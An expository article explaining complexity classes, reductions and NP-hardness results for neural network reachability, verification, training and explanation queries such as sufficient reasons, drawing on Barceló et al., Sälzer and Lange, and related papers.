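# Computational complexity for machine learning interpretability: NP-hardness, parameterized complexity and the conjectures behind them

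## Problems, running times and the classes P and NP

Computational complexity theory classifies problems by how much time or memory a computer needs to solve them as the inputs grow. Interpretability research tries to explain why a trained machine learning model produces the outputs it does. Anyone who has the numbers that make up a neural network can run it on any input, but some simple-sounding questions about its behaviour may take longer to answer than any computer could run. In *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity*, Barceló, Monet and colleagues (2020) worked out how hard it is to compute several kinds of explanation for decision trees, linear models and neural networks. In *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) studied how hard it is to find the working parts inside a network. The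 theorems in both papers rely on a few definitions, most of which date from the 1960s and early 1970s.

### Problems and instances

A decision problem is a question with a yes-or-no answer for every input, such as "Is this whole number prime?" A particular input, say 91, is an instance of the problem. An algorithm solves the problem only if it answers correctly on every instance.

Complexity is a property of a problem, not of a single instance. The answer for a fixed instance is either yes or no, so a one-line program that prints the correct answer solves it, even if nobody knows which answer is correct. A theorem that some question about neural networks is hard therefore applies to methods that must work on all networks, and it implies nothing about any particular network.

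People who want an explanation usually want more than a yes or no. In one example from Barceló and colleagues' paper, an automatic system has rejected an author's submission, and the author wants to know the smallest change that would get it accepted. The standard way to turn this into a decision problem is to add a number k to the input and ask whether changing at most k features can flip the output. Finding the smallest change immediately answers that question, so if the yes-or-no version is hard, finding the change is at least as hard. Conversely, if we have a fast method for the yes-or-no version, we can find the size of the smallest change by running it with k = 1, then 2, then 3, until the answer is yes.

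### Size and running time

The size of an instance is the length of its description in a sensible code, usually measured in bits. For a graph, which is a set of points (vertices) with lines (edges) between some of them, the size is roughly the number of vertices plus the number of edges. For a whole number, the size is the number of digits, not the value. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* illustrates the difference with trial division, which looks for a number's divisors by trying every smaller number in turn. The number of divisions grows in proportion to the value, so each extra binary digit doubles the work, and a 60-digit binary number is already larger than the age of the universe in seconds.

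Running time is the number of elementary steps that an algorithm takes. Instances of the same size can need very different times, so complexity theorists usually use the worst-case running time, which is the largest number of steps the algorithm takes on any instance of size n. An algorithm runs in polynomial time if its worst-case running time stays below a fixed power of n. Cook (2022), in *The P versus NP Problem*, writes this condition as at most nᵏ + k steps, with the same k for every n. The choice of computer hardly affects whether a running time is polynomial. Cook's formal definition uses the Turing machine, a simple model of a computer that Alan Turing introduced in 1936. A Turing machine can generally simulate more efficient designs in the square or cube of their running time, and the cube of a polynomial is still a polynomial.

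Exponential running times, such as 2ⁿ, behave very differently from polynomial ones, as a few values show.

| n | n² | n¹⁰ | 2ⁿ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 10,000,000,000 | 1,024 |
| 50 | 2,500 | about 9.8 × 10¹⁶ | about 1.1 × 10¹⁵ |
| 100 | 10,000 | 10²⁰ | about 1.3 × 10³⁰ |

On a machine that performs a billion steps a second, the running times in the bottom row are ten microseconds, about 3,200 years and about 40 trillion years. In the middle row, 2ⁿ is smaller than n¹⁰ because it overtakes n¹⁰ only at n = 59, after which the gap widens without limit. A computer a thousand times faster multiplies the largest n within reach by about 32 for an algorithm that takes n² steps and by about two for one that takes n¹⁰, but it adds only about ten to the largest n for an algorithm that takes 2ⁿ steps.

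P is the class of decision problems that some algorithm solves in polynomial time. Cook's examples of tasks with such algorithms include finding the shortest route through a road network and solving systems of linear inequalities (linear programming). Problems in P are usually treated as feasible, though this is only approximately right. Cook points out that a program that needs n¹⁰⁰ steps would never finish even at n = 10. Conversely, the Encyclopedia entry notes that a running time of 2 to the power 0.000001n is exponential, yet shorter than n² on inputs of any ordinary size. Cook therefore claims that "polynomial" matches "feasible" only for natural problems, where such running times are rare. Treating polynomial time as feasible also has a technical advantage, because running one polynomial-time program on the output of another still takes polynomial time in total, and many proofs in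 the subject chain programs in this way.

### Three problems about formulas and graphs

Hardness proofs usually start from a problem that theorists already know well. Three of these come up constantly.

3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a logical formula made of three-literal clauses can be made true. A literal is a variable or its negation, a clause is three literals joined by "or", and the formula joins its clauses by "and". Here is an example of Cook's with the variables renamed, where ∨ stands for "or", ∧ for "and" and ¬ for "not":

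(a ∨ b ∨ c) ∧ (¬a ∨ b ∨ ¬c) ∧ (a ∨ ¬b ∨ d) ∧ (¬a ∨ ¬c ∨ ¬d)

The answer is yes. If a and b are true and c and d are false, then a makes the first and third clauses true, b makes the second true, and ¬c makes the last true. Four variables allow only 16 assignments of true and false, so a person could try them all, but 100 variables allow 2¹⁰⁰.

Clique is the problem of deciding whether a graph has k vertices that are all joined to each other. For example, a graph could have the vertices A, B, C and D and the edges AB, AC, BC and CD. The answer is then yes for k = 3, because A, B and C form a triangle, and no for k = 4, because D is joined only to C.

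Vertex Cover is the problem of deciding whether a graph has a set of at most k vertices that touches every edge. In the same small graph, the answer is yes for k = 2, since A and C together touch all four edges. For k = 1 the answer is no, because C alone misses the edge AB and every other vertex misses more edges.

Trying every set of k vertices solves both Clique and Vertex Cover, but a graph with 100 vertices has about 10²⁹ sets of 50. Nobody has found a polynomial-time algorithm for either problem or for 3-SAT.

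### Certificates

Finding an answer to one of these problems may be slow, but we can confirm a yes answer quickly if we are given the right hint, called a certificate. For 3-SAT, the certificate is an assignment that makes the formula true, and we check it by going through the clauses. For Clique, it is a list of k vertices, and we check that every pair is joined by an edge.

NP is the class of decision problems whose yes-answers have a short certificate that a program can check in polynomial time. In Cook's more exact version, a problem belongs to NP if there is a polynomial-time check and a constant k such that an instance w has the answer yes exactly when some string y, of length at most |w|ᵏ, passes the check together with w, where |w| is the length of w. If the answer is no, every such string fails, so a false certificate is never accepted. The length is limited because a certificate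 of exponential length would take exponential time to read.

NP stands for "nondeterministic polynomial time", not "non-polynomial". The name comes from an older definition that used imaginary machines with more than one possible next move. NP is not a class of hard problems, and it includes everything in P, since a checker that can solve a problem itself can ignore the certificate. Cook's example is the problem of recognising composite numbers. This problem is in NP because a divisor is a certificate, so dividing 91 by 7 confirms that 91 is composite. The problem is also in P, though for a long time nobody knew this. Any problem in NP can be solved by trying every possible certificate, but this takes exponential time, so membership of NP sets a fairly high upper limit on difficulty.

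The definition of NP requires certificates only for yes-answers. The class coNP consists of the decision problems whose no-answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. "Is this formula false under every assignment?" belongs to coNP, because a single assignment that makes the formula true proves that the answer is no. A yes-answer is sometimes easy to prove too. For example, suppose a formula contains all eight clauses that use the variables a, b and c, one for each way of placing the negations. Every assignment makes exactly one of the eight false, so the formula can never be true. But nobody knows a kind of certificate that stays short for every formula that is always false, and whether NP and coNP are the same class is an open problem.

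Some problems have certificates for both yes and no answers. One example is whether a number has a divisor between 2 and some limit. Such a divisor proves a yes answer, and the prime factorisation proves a no answer. For instance, 91 = 7 × 13 has no divisor between 2 and 6, because both factors are prime and greater than 6. For a number with hundreds of digits, both kinds of certificate are still easy to check, but finding one may be infeasible.

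### A small network and three questions about it

The neural network in the simplest hardness proofs is a multilayer perceptron (MLP), which consists of successive layers of units. Its input is a row of n features, each either 0 or 1. Each unit in the first layer multiplies every feature by a weight, then adds the products and a further number called the bias. It applies a simple nonlinear function to the total z, here the step function, which gives 1 if z ≥ 0 and 0 if z < 0. Units in later layers do the same with the outputs of the layer before. The last layer has a single unit, whose output is the network's answer.

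Here is a network with three features, x₁, x₂ and x₃, and two hidden units:

- h₁ = step(x₁ + x₂ − 2)
- h₂ = step(x₃ − x₁ − 1)
- output = step(h₁ + h₂ − 1)

The unit h₁ gives 1 only when x₁ and x₂ are both 1, and h₂ gives 1 only when x₃ is 1 and x₁ is 0. The output is 1 if either unit gives 1, so the network outputs x₂ when x₁ is 1 and x₃ when x₁ is 0.

Barceló and colleagues use a slightly different model, in which only the output unit is a step unit and the hidden units apply the ReLU function, max(0, z), which is common in practice. The difference matters little for questions about which outputs a network gives on which inputs, because two ReLU units can replace one step unit. When the weights and bias are whole numbers, step(z) equals ReLU(z + 1) − ReLU(z), and one can always scale fractions up to whole numbers first.

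In their paper, the size of a network is roughly the total number of binary digits in the numerators and denominators of its weights and biases. A network with 100 features and one hidden layer of 50 units has 5,050 weights and 51 biases, which fit in a short file. But it can receive 2¹⁰⁰ different inputs, far too many to tabulate its behaviour. The same mismatch between a short description and an enormous range of behaviour makes 3-SAT difficult.

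Researchers have put three questions to networks of this kind, and the small example has an answer to each.

*Does the network ever output 1?* The example network does, for instance on the input (1, 1, 0). This is a safety question if an output of 1 stands for something dangerous. *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) studies a more general form of the question for that reason. A fast algorithm for it could guarantee that a network never produces some undesired class of outputs.

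A sufficient reason is a set of input features whose values alone fix the model's output, whatever the other features are. On (1, 1, 0), x₁ and x₂ form a sufficient reason because the output is 1 whenever both are 1, whatever x₃ is. No single feature fixes the output by itself. Barceló and colleagues imagine a journal giving this type of explanation when it rejects a paper for running to more than ten pages in a font smaller than 11 points, where nothing else about the paper made any difference. The decision problem is whether a sufficient reason with at most k features exists.

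One question about a network is which part of it produces a given output. On the input (1, 1, 0) it is h₁, because the output is still 1 if h₂ is deleted but drops to 0 if h₁ is deleted. Interpretability researchers call a part that accounts for a given behaviour of the whole network a circuit. According to Adolfi and colleagues, the hypothesis behind the search for circuits is that networks might implement their capabilities through small ones. The corresponding decision problem asks whether there is a circuit with at most k units. On the input (0, 0, 1) the roles of h₁ and h₂ are reversed, so the answer can depend on whether the circuit has to match the whole network on one input or on all of them.

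The question whether a network outputs 1 on some input is in NP. The certificate is an input on which the network outputs 1, and it is short because it has only n bits. Checking it requires running the network once, which takes about one multiplication and one addition per weight, well within polynomial time. If the network never outputs 1, no input passes the check. The opposite question, whether the network outputs 0 on every input, is therefore in coNP, and an input on which it outputs 1 is a certificate for the answer no.

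This argument has a gap when inputs can be arbitrary real numbers, as Sälzer and Lange allow. They found that an earlier proof by Katz and colleagues had used the same certificate without showing that it is short. A real number can have infinitely many digits, and the proof did not rule out that every suitable input needed an enormous number of them. Sälzer and Lange closed the gap with a different certificate. The graph of the ReLU function consists of two straight pieces, and their certificate records which piece each unit is on. With the pieces fixed, all the network's equations are linear, and linear programming can find a suitable input, or show that there is none, in polynomial time. It also follows that whenever a suitable input exists, one with a short description does. The gap does not arise when the features are binary.

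The obvious certificate for a sufficient reason is a list of k features, but this certificate seems hard to check. To confirm that 10 features out of 100 determine the output, one would apparently have to run the network on all 2⁹⁰ ways of filling in the other 90.

Proving that a problem is in NP does not settle whether it has a fast algorithm. The P versus NP question, which is still open, is whether a polynomial-time algorithm exists for every decision problem whose yes-answers have short, quickly checkable certificates. If P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm can decide whether any given network ever outputs 1. Hardness results about neural networks usually show that a problem is NP-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. These results rule out a polynomial-time algorithm only on the assumption that P ≠ NP.

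## How a reduction proves that a question about networks is NP-hard

Nobody has proved that any problem in NP lacks a polynomial-time algorithm, so complexity theorists instead compare problems with each other, using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a polynomial-time program that turns every instance x of A into an instance f(x) of B, where the answer to f(x) is yes exactly when the answer to x is yes. The program does not have to solve x to do this.

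The translation from Clique to Vertex Cover is a simple example. An instance of Clique is a graph with n vertices and a number k. The translation builds the complement graph, which has the same vertices but joins two of them exactly when the original does not. The Vertex Cover question is whether n − k vertices can touch every edge of the complement. If k vertices are all joined to each other in the original, the complement has no edges among them, so each of its edges touches one of the other n − k. Conversely, if n − k vertices touch every edge of the complement, it has no edges among the remaining k, so the original joins them all. In the earlier four-vertex graph, with edges AB, AC, BC and CD, the complement has only the edges AD and BD. Vertex D touches both, and the remaining vertices A, B and C form a triangle in the original.

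### Which way the argument runs

If A reduces to B, a fast algorithm for B gives a fast algorithm for A, because we can translate an instance of A into an instance of B and run the algorithm for B on it. So if A has no fast algorithm, B has none either. To prove that a new problem is hard, we therefore translate a problem already known to be hard into the new one.

To show that a question about a neural network is NP-hard, a reduction can translate 3-SAT into that question. It is an easy mistake to translate the question into 3-SAT instead, which proves only that the question is no harder than 3-SAT. Easy problems can be translated into 3-SAT too. For example, a program can translate "Is this number even?" by looking at the last digit. If the number is even, the program prints a fixed formula that has a solution, and if it is odd, the program prints another that has none.

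Engineers translate questions into a hard problem so that they can use software written for that problem, and theorists do so to show that a question belongs to NP. Sälzer and Lange describe a translation from questions about a network's possible outputs to mixed-integer linear programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers. The translation works only if the values inside the network have known bounds. Because the target problem is in NP, the translation shows that the network question is in NP too. Proving that the network question is hard requires a reduction in the other direction, from a problem known to be hard to the network question.

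A problem is NP-hard if every problem in NP reduces to it. An NP-hard problem that belongs to NP is NP-complete. All NP-complete problems reduce to each other, so a polynomial-time algorithm for one would give polynomial-time algorithms for all of them.

### The first NP-complete problems

A problem is NP-hard if every one of the infinitely many problems in NP reduces to it. In 1971, Stephen Cook gave all these reductions at once for the problem of deciding whether a logical formula can be made true. Leonid Levin, working independently in the Soviet Union, published a similar result in 1973. The proof of what is now called the Cook–Levin theorem uses the fact that every problem in NP has a fast program for checking certificates.

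Suppose the checker is a Turing machine that takes T steps on an instance w and a proposed certificate y. It can use at most about T memory cells, so a table with T rows and T columns can record the run, with one row for the contents of memory after each step. The formula has a variable for every statement of the form "after step t, cell c holds symbol s", and similar variables for the machine's position and internal state. One group of clauses requires the first row to contain w but leaves the certificate's cells open. Another requires each row to follow from the row above by the machine's rules. This group stays small because a Turing machine changes only one cell per step, so each entry depends on three neighbouring entries in the row above. The remaining clauses require the checker to accept at the end of the run.

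Some assignment makes this formula true exactly when some certificate passes the check. T is polynomial in the length of w, and the table has about T² entries, so a program can write the formula down in polynomial time. Extra variables can split any clause with more than three literals. For example, (a ∨ b ∨ c ∨ d) becomes (a ∨ b ∨ e) ∧ (¬e ∨ c ∨ d), and some value of e makes both new clauses true exactly when the old clause is true. So 3-SAT is NP-complete too.

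After that, a single reduction from 3-SAT, or from any other NP-hard problem, was enough to prove that a new problem is NP-hard, because two reductions in a row form a reduction. In 1972 Richard Karp published a list of 21 NP-complete problems, all connected to satisfiability by chains of reductions. The list includes Clique, Vertex Cover and problems about colouring graphs, packing a knapsack and scheduling jobs. Few of these resemble logic problems, and the list persuaded many researchers that NP-completeness was common. It also gave later proofs a choice of starting points. For neural networks, 3-SAT is often the most convenient, because a threshold unit can easily check a clause.

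### Turning a formula into a network

We already know that the question "Does this network ever output 1?" is in NP when the features are binary. To show that it is also NP-hard, we need a fast way to turn any 3-SAT formula into a network that outputs 1 on some input exactly when the formula can be made true.

Give the network one input feature for each variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. Each clause becomes a hidden step unit, which should output 1 when at least one of the clause's literals is true. A plain variable x adds x to the number of true literals, and a negated variable adds 1 − x. If p of the literals are negated, the number of true literals is

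(sum of the positive inputs) − (sum of the negated inputs) + p.

This has to be at least 1, so the unit should output 1 when

(sum of the positive inputs) − (sum of the negated inputs) ≥ 1 − p.

The unit therefore needs a weight of 1 for each plain variable, −1 for each negated one and 0 for variables outside the clause, with a bias of p − 1. If the formula has m clauses, the output unit adds the outputs of the m clause units and outputs 1 when the total is at least m, which happens only if every clause unit outputs 1.

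Take the formula

(x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ x₂ ∨ x₃) ∧ (¬x₁ ∨ ¬x₂ ∨ x₃).

Its clauses have zero, one and two negated literals. The table gives the total z that each unit computes and what happens on two inputs.

| Unit | Total z | On (0, 1, 0) | On (1, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| h₁ | x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1 | z = 0, gives 1 | z = 1, gives 1 |
| h₂ | x₂ + x₃ − x₁ | z = 1, gives 1 | z = 0, gives 1 |
| h₃ | x₃ − x₁ − x₂ + 1 | z = 0, gives 1 | z = −1, gives 0 |
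| output | h₁ + h₂ + h₃ − 3 | z = 0, gives 1 | z = −1, gives 0 |

The assignment with only x₂ true satisfies the formula, and the network outputs 1 on it. If x₁ and x₂ are true and x₃ is false, all three literals of the last clause are false, so h₃ and the network both output 0.

These two inputs are only examples. The proof is the counting argument, which shows that for every formula and every input, the network outputs 1 exactly when the corresponding assignment makes the formula true. This includes formulas with no solution, such as the earlier one with all eight clauses on three variables. The network for that formula has eight hidden units, and on each input one of them outputs 0, so the network never outputs 1.

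The translation is also fast. A formula with 100 variables and 400 clauses becomes a network with 40,400 weights, nearly all of them 0, and a program can write them down in one pass through the formula. So the question is NP-hard. It is also in NP, which makes it NP-complete.

Barceló and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether changing at most k features can flip the output of an MLP. The same network gives one way to prove the hardness. The translation first checks whether the formula is true when every variable is false. If so, the formula has a solution, and the translation returns any fixed instance whose answer is yes. If not, the network outputs 0 on the all-zero input, and we ask whether changing at most n of the n features can flip this. Every other input is within n changes, so the answer is yes exactly when the formula has a solution. Because a limit of n changes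 excludes no input, the proof also shows that it is hard to decide whether the output can change at all. For a single step unit with no hidden layer, Barceló and colleagues found that the problem is in P. An algorithm can calculate how far each change would move the total towards the threshold and make the largest changes first.

### What follows for networks

Suppose a program could determine in polynomial time whether any given network ever outputs 1. We could then solve every problem in NP in polynomial time by translating each instance into a network and running the program on it. For example, we could find the prime factors of numbers hundreds of digits long by using the program to answer a series of questions about whether a number has a divisor below some limit. If P ≠ NP, no such program exists, so on some networks any tool for this question must take more than polynomial time, give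 a wrong answer, or give no answer.

The construction uses only networks with one hidden layer and, if no clause repeats a variable, weights of −1, 0 and 1. The question is therefore NP-hard for every class of networks that contains these.

The question may be much easier for a class of networks that excludes the ones built in the reduction. If no weight is negative, for example, raising an input can never lower the output of a step unit, so we can settle the question by running the network once with every feature set to 1. We also can't conclude anything from the reduction about any single trained network. The networks in the proof are built to encode formulas, and the proof doesn't show whether training on real data produces networks that are hard in the same way.

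### Verifying a network

Engineers who want guarantees about a network ask more general versions of the same question. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) gives robustness as an example of a property that can be defined precisely. Small changes to an image should not completely change how the network classifies it. To verify such a property, one looks for an input that violates it or proves that none exists.

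Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017), in *Reluplex*, studied this problem for networks that advise unmanned aircraft on how to avoid collisions. They wanted to prove, for example, that a network always reports no conflict when the other aircraft is far enough away. An instance of the problem is a ReLU network with linear constraints on its inputs and outputs, and the question is whether some input and its output satisfy them. If the constraints describe a violation of the property, the answer "no" means that the property holds. They showed that the problem is NP-complete, though their solver proved properties of networks with 300 ReLU units each.

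Their reduction also starts from 3-SAT. If t is the sum of the values of a clause's three literals, their clause unit computes 1 − max(0, 1 − t), which is 0 if t = 0 and 1 if t is 1, 2 or 3. The output constraint then requires the clause units to add up to the number of clauses. This works if every input is 0 or 1, but the inputs in their problem are real numbers. Linear constraints can restrict an input to the range from 0 to 1, but if they allow both 0 and 1, they also allow every value in between.

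To push the inputs towards 0 or 1, Katz and colleagues added a small piece of network for each input x. It computes

max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε),

where ε is a tiny positive number, and they required the result to lie between 0 and ε. They intended this to force x to be within ε of 0 or 1. Sälzer and Lange (2021), in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks*, pointed out that it does not, because the result lies in that range for every x from 0 to 1.

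If every input is 1/2, every literal also has the value 1/2, negated or not, so the three literals of each clause add up to 3/2 and every clause unit outputs 1. The network then meets all its constraints whatever the formula was, so even formulas with no solution become instances whose answer is yes. The reduction is therefore incorrect, because a formula with no solution must become an instance whose answer is no.

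The theorem itself was right, and Sälzer and Lange repaired the proof by replacing the extra piece with one that computes max(0, 1/2 − x) + max(0, x − 1/2) − 1/2 and requiring the result to be 0. The two ReLU terms add up to the distance between x and 1/2, so the result is 0 only if x is exactly 0 or 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the proof slightly differently in a later version of their paper.

Sälzer and Lange went on to show that a single hidden layer and a single output are enough for NP-hardness. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, their network has 2n + m ReLU units and computes

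y = (sum over the variables of |xᵢ − 1/2|) − (sum over the clauses of max(0, 1 − tⱼ)),

where tⱼ is the sum of the literal values in clause j. The inputs must lie between 0 and 1, and the question is whether y can equal n/2. The first sum reaches n/2 only if every input is 0 or 1, and the second sum can only lower the total, by 1 for each false clause. For the three-clause formula above, the target is 3/2. The input (0, 1, 0) reaches it, (1, 1, 0) gives only 1/2 because one clause is false, and the input with every feature at 1/2, which defeated the earlier proof, gives 0.

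Restricting the weights does not make the problem much easier. Sälzer and Lange proved that, for any fixed positive numbers c and d, it stays NP-hard even if every weight and bias is −c, 0 or d. Limiting the number of ReLU units does make it easier, because once we fix which units are active, the rest is linear programming. With ten ReLU units, there are at most 1,024 linear programs to solve.

Froese, Grillo and colleagues (2025), in *Parameterized Hardness of Zonotope Containment and Neural Network Verification*, studied whether a ReLU network ever gives a positive output when its inputs can be any real numbers. They proved that deciding this is NP-hard even for networks with a single input, provided that the number of layers can grow.

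Froese and colleagues encode a whole assignment as one number. Suppose a formula has ten variables, numbered 0 to 9, and we want to know whether setting exactly three of them to true can satisfy it. The input 472 then stands for making variables 4, 7 and 2 true. The first hidden layer compares the input with 100, 200 and so on up to 900. Four of these are no larger than 472, so the first digit is 4. The network subtracts 400 and finds the next digit in the same way in the next layer. The last few layers check whether the chosen variables satisfy the formula. They are designed so that, if no choice of three variables satisfies it, no real-number input gives a positive output.

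The hardness here depends on the network's depth. With one input and a fixed number of layers, the graph of the network's function has only polynomially many straight pieces, so a program can check them one at a time.

### Training a network

Training a network means looking for weights that fit given examples, whereas verification looks for an input to a given network. Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest showed in 1988 that training can be NP-complete even for a network of three units. In their theorem, as *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) states it, the instance is a list of binary inputs, each labelled 0 or 1, and the question is whether a network with two hidden threshold units and one output threshold unit can classify all of them correctly. The number of features can grow, but the network stays the same size. For a single threshold unit, linear programming answers the question in polynomial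 time.

This is a worst-case result, but it shows that a network may be able to represent a solution that no fast general method can find.

More recent work has studied which quantities make ReLU networks hard to train. According to *Complexity of Training ReLU Neural Network* (2018), training a network with two ReLU units is NP-hard, but takes only polynomial time if the number of input features is fixed. Froese and Hertrich (2023), in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension*, showed that training is still NP-hard with just two input features if the number of hidden units can grow, so high-dimensional data is not the only source of hardness. The table lists the results for networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and one output that adds up their weighted values.

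| Input features | Hidden units | Finding the best weights |
|---|---|---|
| can grow | one | NP-hard, but in polynomial time we can tell whether a perfect fit exists |
| can grow | fixed, two or more | NP-hard, even to tell whether a perfect fit exists |
| fixed, two or more | can grow | NP-hard, even to tell whether a perfect fit exists |
| fixed | fixed | polynomial time for the usual convex error measures |
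| can grow | at least as many as examples | a perfect fit always exists, unless two examples contradict each other |

Froese and Hertrich's proof starts from a variant of 3-SAT in which every clause must have exactly one true literal. They place data points in the plane so that a function made from four ReLU units can fit them only if it forms a straight ridge, which rises from 0 to 1, stays level and then falls back to 0. Each ridge can have one of a few slopes, and the slope encodes a choice about the formula. Because it is already hard to tell whether a perfect fit exists, it is also hard to find a fit whose error is within some factor of the smallest possible error. An algorithm that always came within a factor of 1,000 would have to find an error of 0 whenever one was possible, since 1,000 times 0 is 0.

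Training also shows why theorists distinguish NP-hard from NP-complete. The natural certificate is a list of weights, but the weights are real numbers and may have no short description. Froese and Hertrich cite a proof by Bertschinger and colleagues that training a network with two inputs and two outputs is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution. That problem is NP-hard but probably not in NP.

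Some networks of fixed size can be trained in polynomial time. *New Complexity-Theoretic Frontiers of Tractability for Neural Network Training* (Brand, Ganian and Rocton, 2026; first appeared in 2023) gives an algorithm that does this for every fixed ReLU architecture in which each hidden unit feeds into at most one other unit. The network may have several hidden layers and several outputs. The paper also shows how to convert any fixed architecture into a larger one of the same depth that the algorithm can train and that can represent at least as much. Whether every fixed architecture can be trained in polynomial time without this conversion was still open in 2023.

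Choosing the architecture can be hard too. *NP-Hardness of Minimizing Neurons in Two-Hidden-Layer ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) proves that finding the smallest number of hidden units is NP-hard for networks with two hidden layers, even with only one input and one output.

All these theorems are about finding the best weights, or the smallest network, of a prescribed form. Learning something useful from data can be easier. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness* (Blanc, Koch and colleagues, 2025) describes an example by Leonard Pitt and Leslie Valiant. Suppose the labels come from a threshold unit whose weights are all 0 or 1. No polynomial-time method can reliably learn a good unit of the same form, unless randomised algorithms can solve every problem in NP in polynomial time. But if the learner may use any weights, the task is easy, because linear programming can find a threshold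 unit that fits the data.

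## Explanation questions that are harder than NP

A proposed sufficient reason is correct if no way of filling in the other features changes the output. Barceló and colleagues proved that checking this is coNP-complete for MLPs, meaning that the problem is in coNP and every problem in coNP reduces to it.

The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether a logical formula is true under every assignment. An MLP can compute any formula, because the ReLU unit max(0, 1 − x) computes "not" and max(0, x + y − 1) computes "and", which together give "or". The translation builds the network for the formula and runs it once, with every feature at 0. If the output is 0, the formula is not always true, and the translation returns a fixed instance whose answer is no. If the output is 1, it returns the question of whether the empty set of features is a sufficient reason for this output. The answer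 is yes exactly when the network outputs 1 on every input.

### "There is" followed by "for all"

Searching for a small sufficient reason adds a "there is" in front of this check. The problem is to decide whether there is a set of at most k features such that the output stays the same for every way of filling in the others. This combines the single "there is" of an NP problem with the single "for all" of a coNP problem. Σ₂ᵖ (read "sigma-two-p") is the class of problems of the form "there is an x such that for all y", where the lengths of x and y are polynomial in the size of the instance and the condition on them can be checked quickly.

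In the class Π₂ᵖ, "for all" comes before "there is". An example is deciding whether, for every input, there is a change to only the features in S that flips the output. Each further switch between "there is" and "for all" gives another pair of classes, and together the classes form the polynomial hierarchy. NP and coNP are its first level, and Σ₂ᵖ and Π₂ᵖ are its second. Most theorists believe that each level contains problems that the levels below it do not, but nobody has proved this.

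If P = NP, the whole hierarchy collapses to P. A polynomial-time algorithm could then settle the "for all" part of a Σ₂ᵖ question, leaving an NP question that could also be solved in polynomial time. So the assumption that P ≠ NP rules out polynomial-time algorithms for both NP-hard and Σ₂ᵖ-hard problems.

The difference matters when we have a tool that is good at NP problems in practice, such as a neural network verifier. One call to an ideal verifier settles whether a network ever outputs 1. But under standard assumptions no polynomial number of calls is enough to find the smallest sufficient reason for a general network, as Refaeli, Elboher and colleagues (2026) point out in *Do Feature Interactions Break Explainability?*

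Most tools that give guaranteed explanations of networks therefore settle for a set of features from which none can be dropped. They start with all the features and test them one at a time, dropping a feature if the verifier confirms that the remaining ones still fix the output. This takes one verifier call per feature. The final set may be far larger than the smallest one, and it depends on the order in which the features are tested. Suppose a model outputs 1 when x₁ is 1 or when x₂ and x₃ are both 1, and in the input being explained all three are 1. A tool that tests x₁ first will drop it and end with x₂ and x₃, although x₁ alone would have been enough.

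### Counting completions

Sometimes people want to know how often an output occurs rather than whether it always does. In Barceló and colleagues' example of the automatic journal editor, an author might learn that the journal accepts only 1 in 20 papers that never cite it. For a model with binary features, the corresponding problem is to fix some of the features and count the ways of filling in the others that make the output 1.

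#P (read "sharp P") is the class of problems that ask how many certificates exist, not just whether one does. The standard #P-complete problem is to count the assignments that make a formula true. Counting is at least as hard as deciding, since the count shows immediately whether it is zero. It is probably much harder. Seinosuke Toda proved in 1991 that a polynomial-time program that could get such counts for free could solve every problem in the polynomial hierarchy.

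### Three queries on three kinds of model

People often say that decision trees and linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. Barceló and colleagues used complexity theory to test this claim on three kinds of model with binary features. The first is the free binary decision diagram, a flowchart in which each test looks at one feature and no path tests the same feature twice. A decision tree is a diagram of this kind whose branches never rejoin. The second is the perceptron, a linear model with a single step unit and no hidden layer. The third is the MLP. The table gives their results for the three queries and for checking a proposed sufficient reason.

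| Question | Decision diagrams | Perceptrons | MLPs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Can changing at most k features flip the output? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Is there a sufficient reason with at most k features? | NP-complete | P | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| Is this set of features a sufficient reason? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| How many completions give the output 1? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

Barceló and colleagues call one class of models strictly more "c-interpretable" than another, with respect to a question, if the question lies in a lower complexity class for the first and is hard for a higher class for the second. By this definition, decision diagrams are more interpretable than MLPs in every row of the table. Perceptrons are also more interpretable than MLPs, except in the last row, where they tie. Neither decision diagrams nor perceptrons are more interpretable than the other overall, because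 the question about small sufficient reasons is easier for perceptrons and counting is easier for decision diagrams. The hardness proofs for MLPs need only a few layers, so the table does not distinguish shallow networks from deep ones. Barceló and colleagues used parameterized complexity for that comparison.

This definition of interpretability measures how much work a computer must do to find an explanation, not whether a reader can understand it. The smallest sufficient reason for a decision by a perceptron with a million weights is easy to compute, but it may contain hundreds of thousands of features. Barceló and colleagues do not claim that their definition is the right one.

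**Why small sufficient reasons are easy to find for perceptrons.** Take a perceptron with the total 4x₁ − 3x₂ + 2x₃ + x₄ − 2 and the input (1, 0, 1, 0). The total is 4, so the output is 1, and it stays 1 as long as the total falls by no more than 4. If we leave x₁ free, it can become 0, which lowers the total by 4. Freeing x₂ can lower the total by 3, and freeing x₃ can lower it by 2. Freeing x₄ can only raise it. These reductions add up, so an algorithm can start by freeing the features that lower the total least. Freeing x₄ and x₃ lowers the total by at most 2, but freeing x₂ as well could lower it by 5. So x₁ and x₂ form a sufficient reason, and no single feature does.

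We can easily check a proposed sufficient reason for a decision tree by deleting the branches that contradict the fixed features and seeing whether the remaining leaves all agree. But finding a small sufficient reason is NP-hard. The proof reduces from the NP-complete problem of deciding whether k vertices can dominate a directed graph without cycles. A set of vertices dominates the graph if every vertex outside the set has an arrow coming in from a vertex inside it.

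The translation gives the tree one feature per vertex and tests the vertices in reverse order, so every arrow comes from a vertex tested later than the one it points to. For the graph A → B → C, the tree tests C first. If C is 0, the tree outputs 1 only if some vertex with an arrow into C is 1, and here the only such vertex is B. If C is 1, the tree tests B next, and if B is 0, it outputs 1 only if A is 1. If B and C are both 1, the tree outputs the value of A, which has no incoming arrows.

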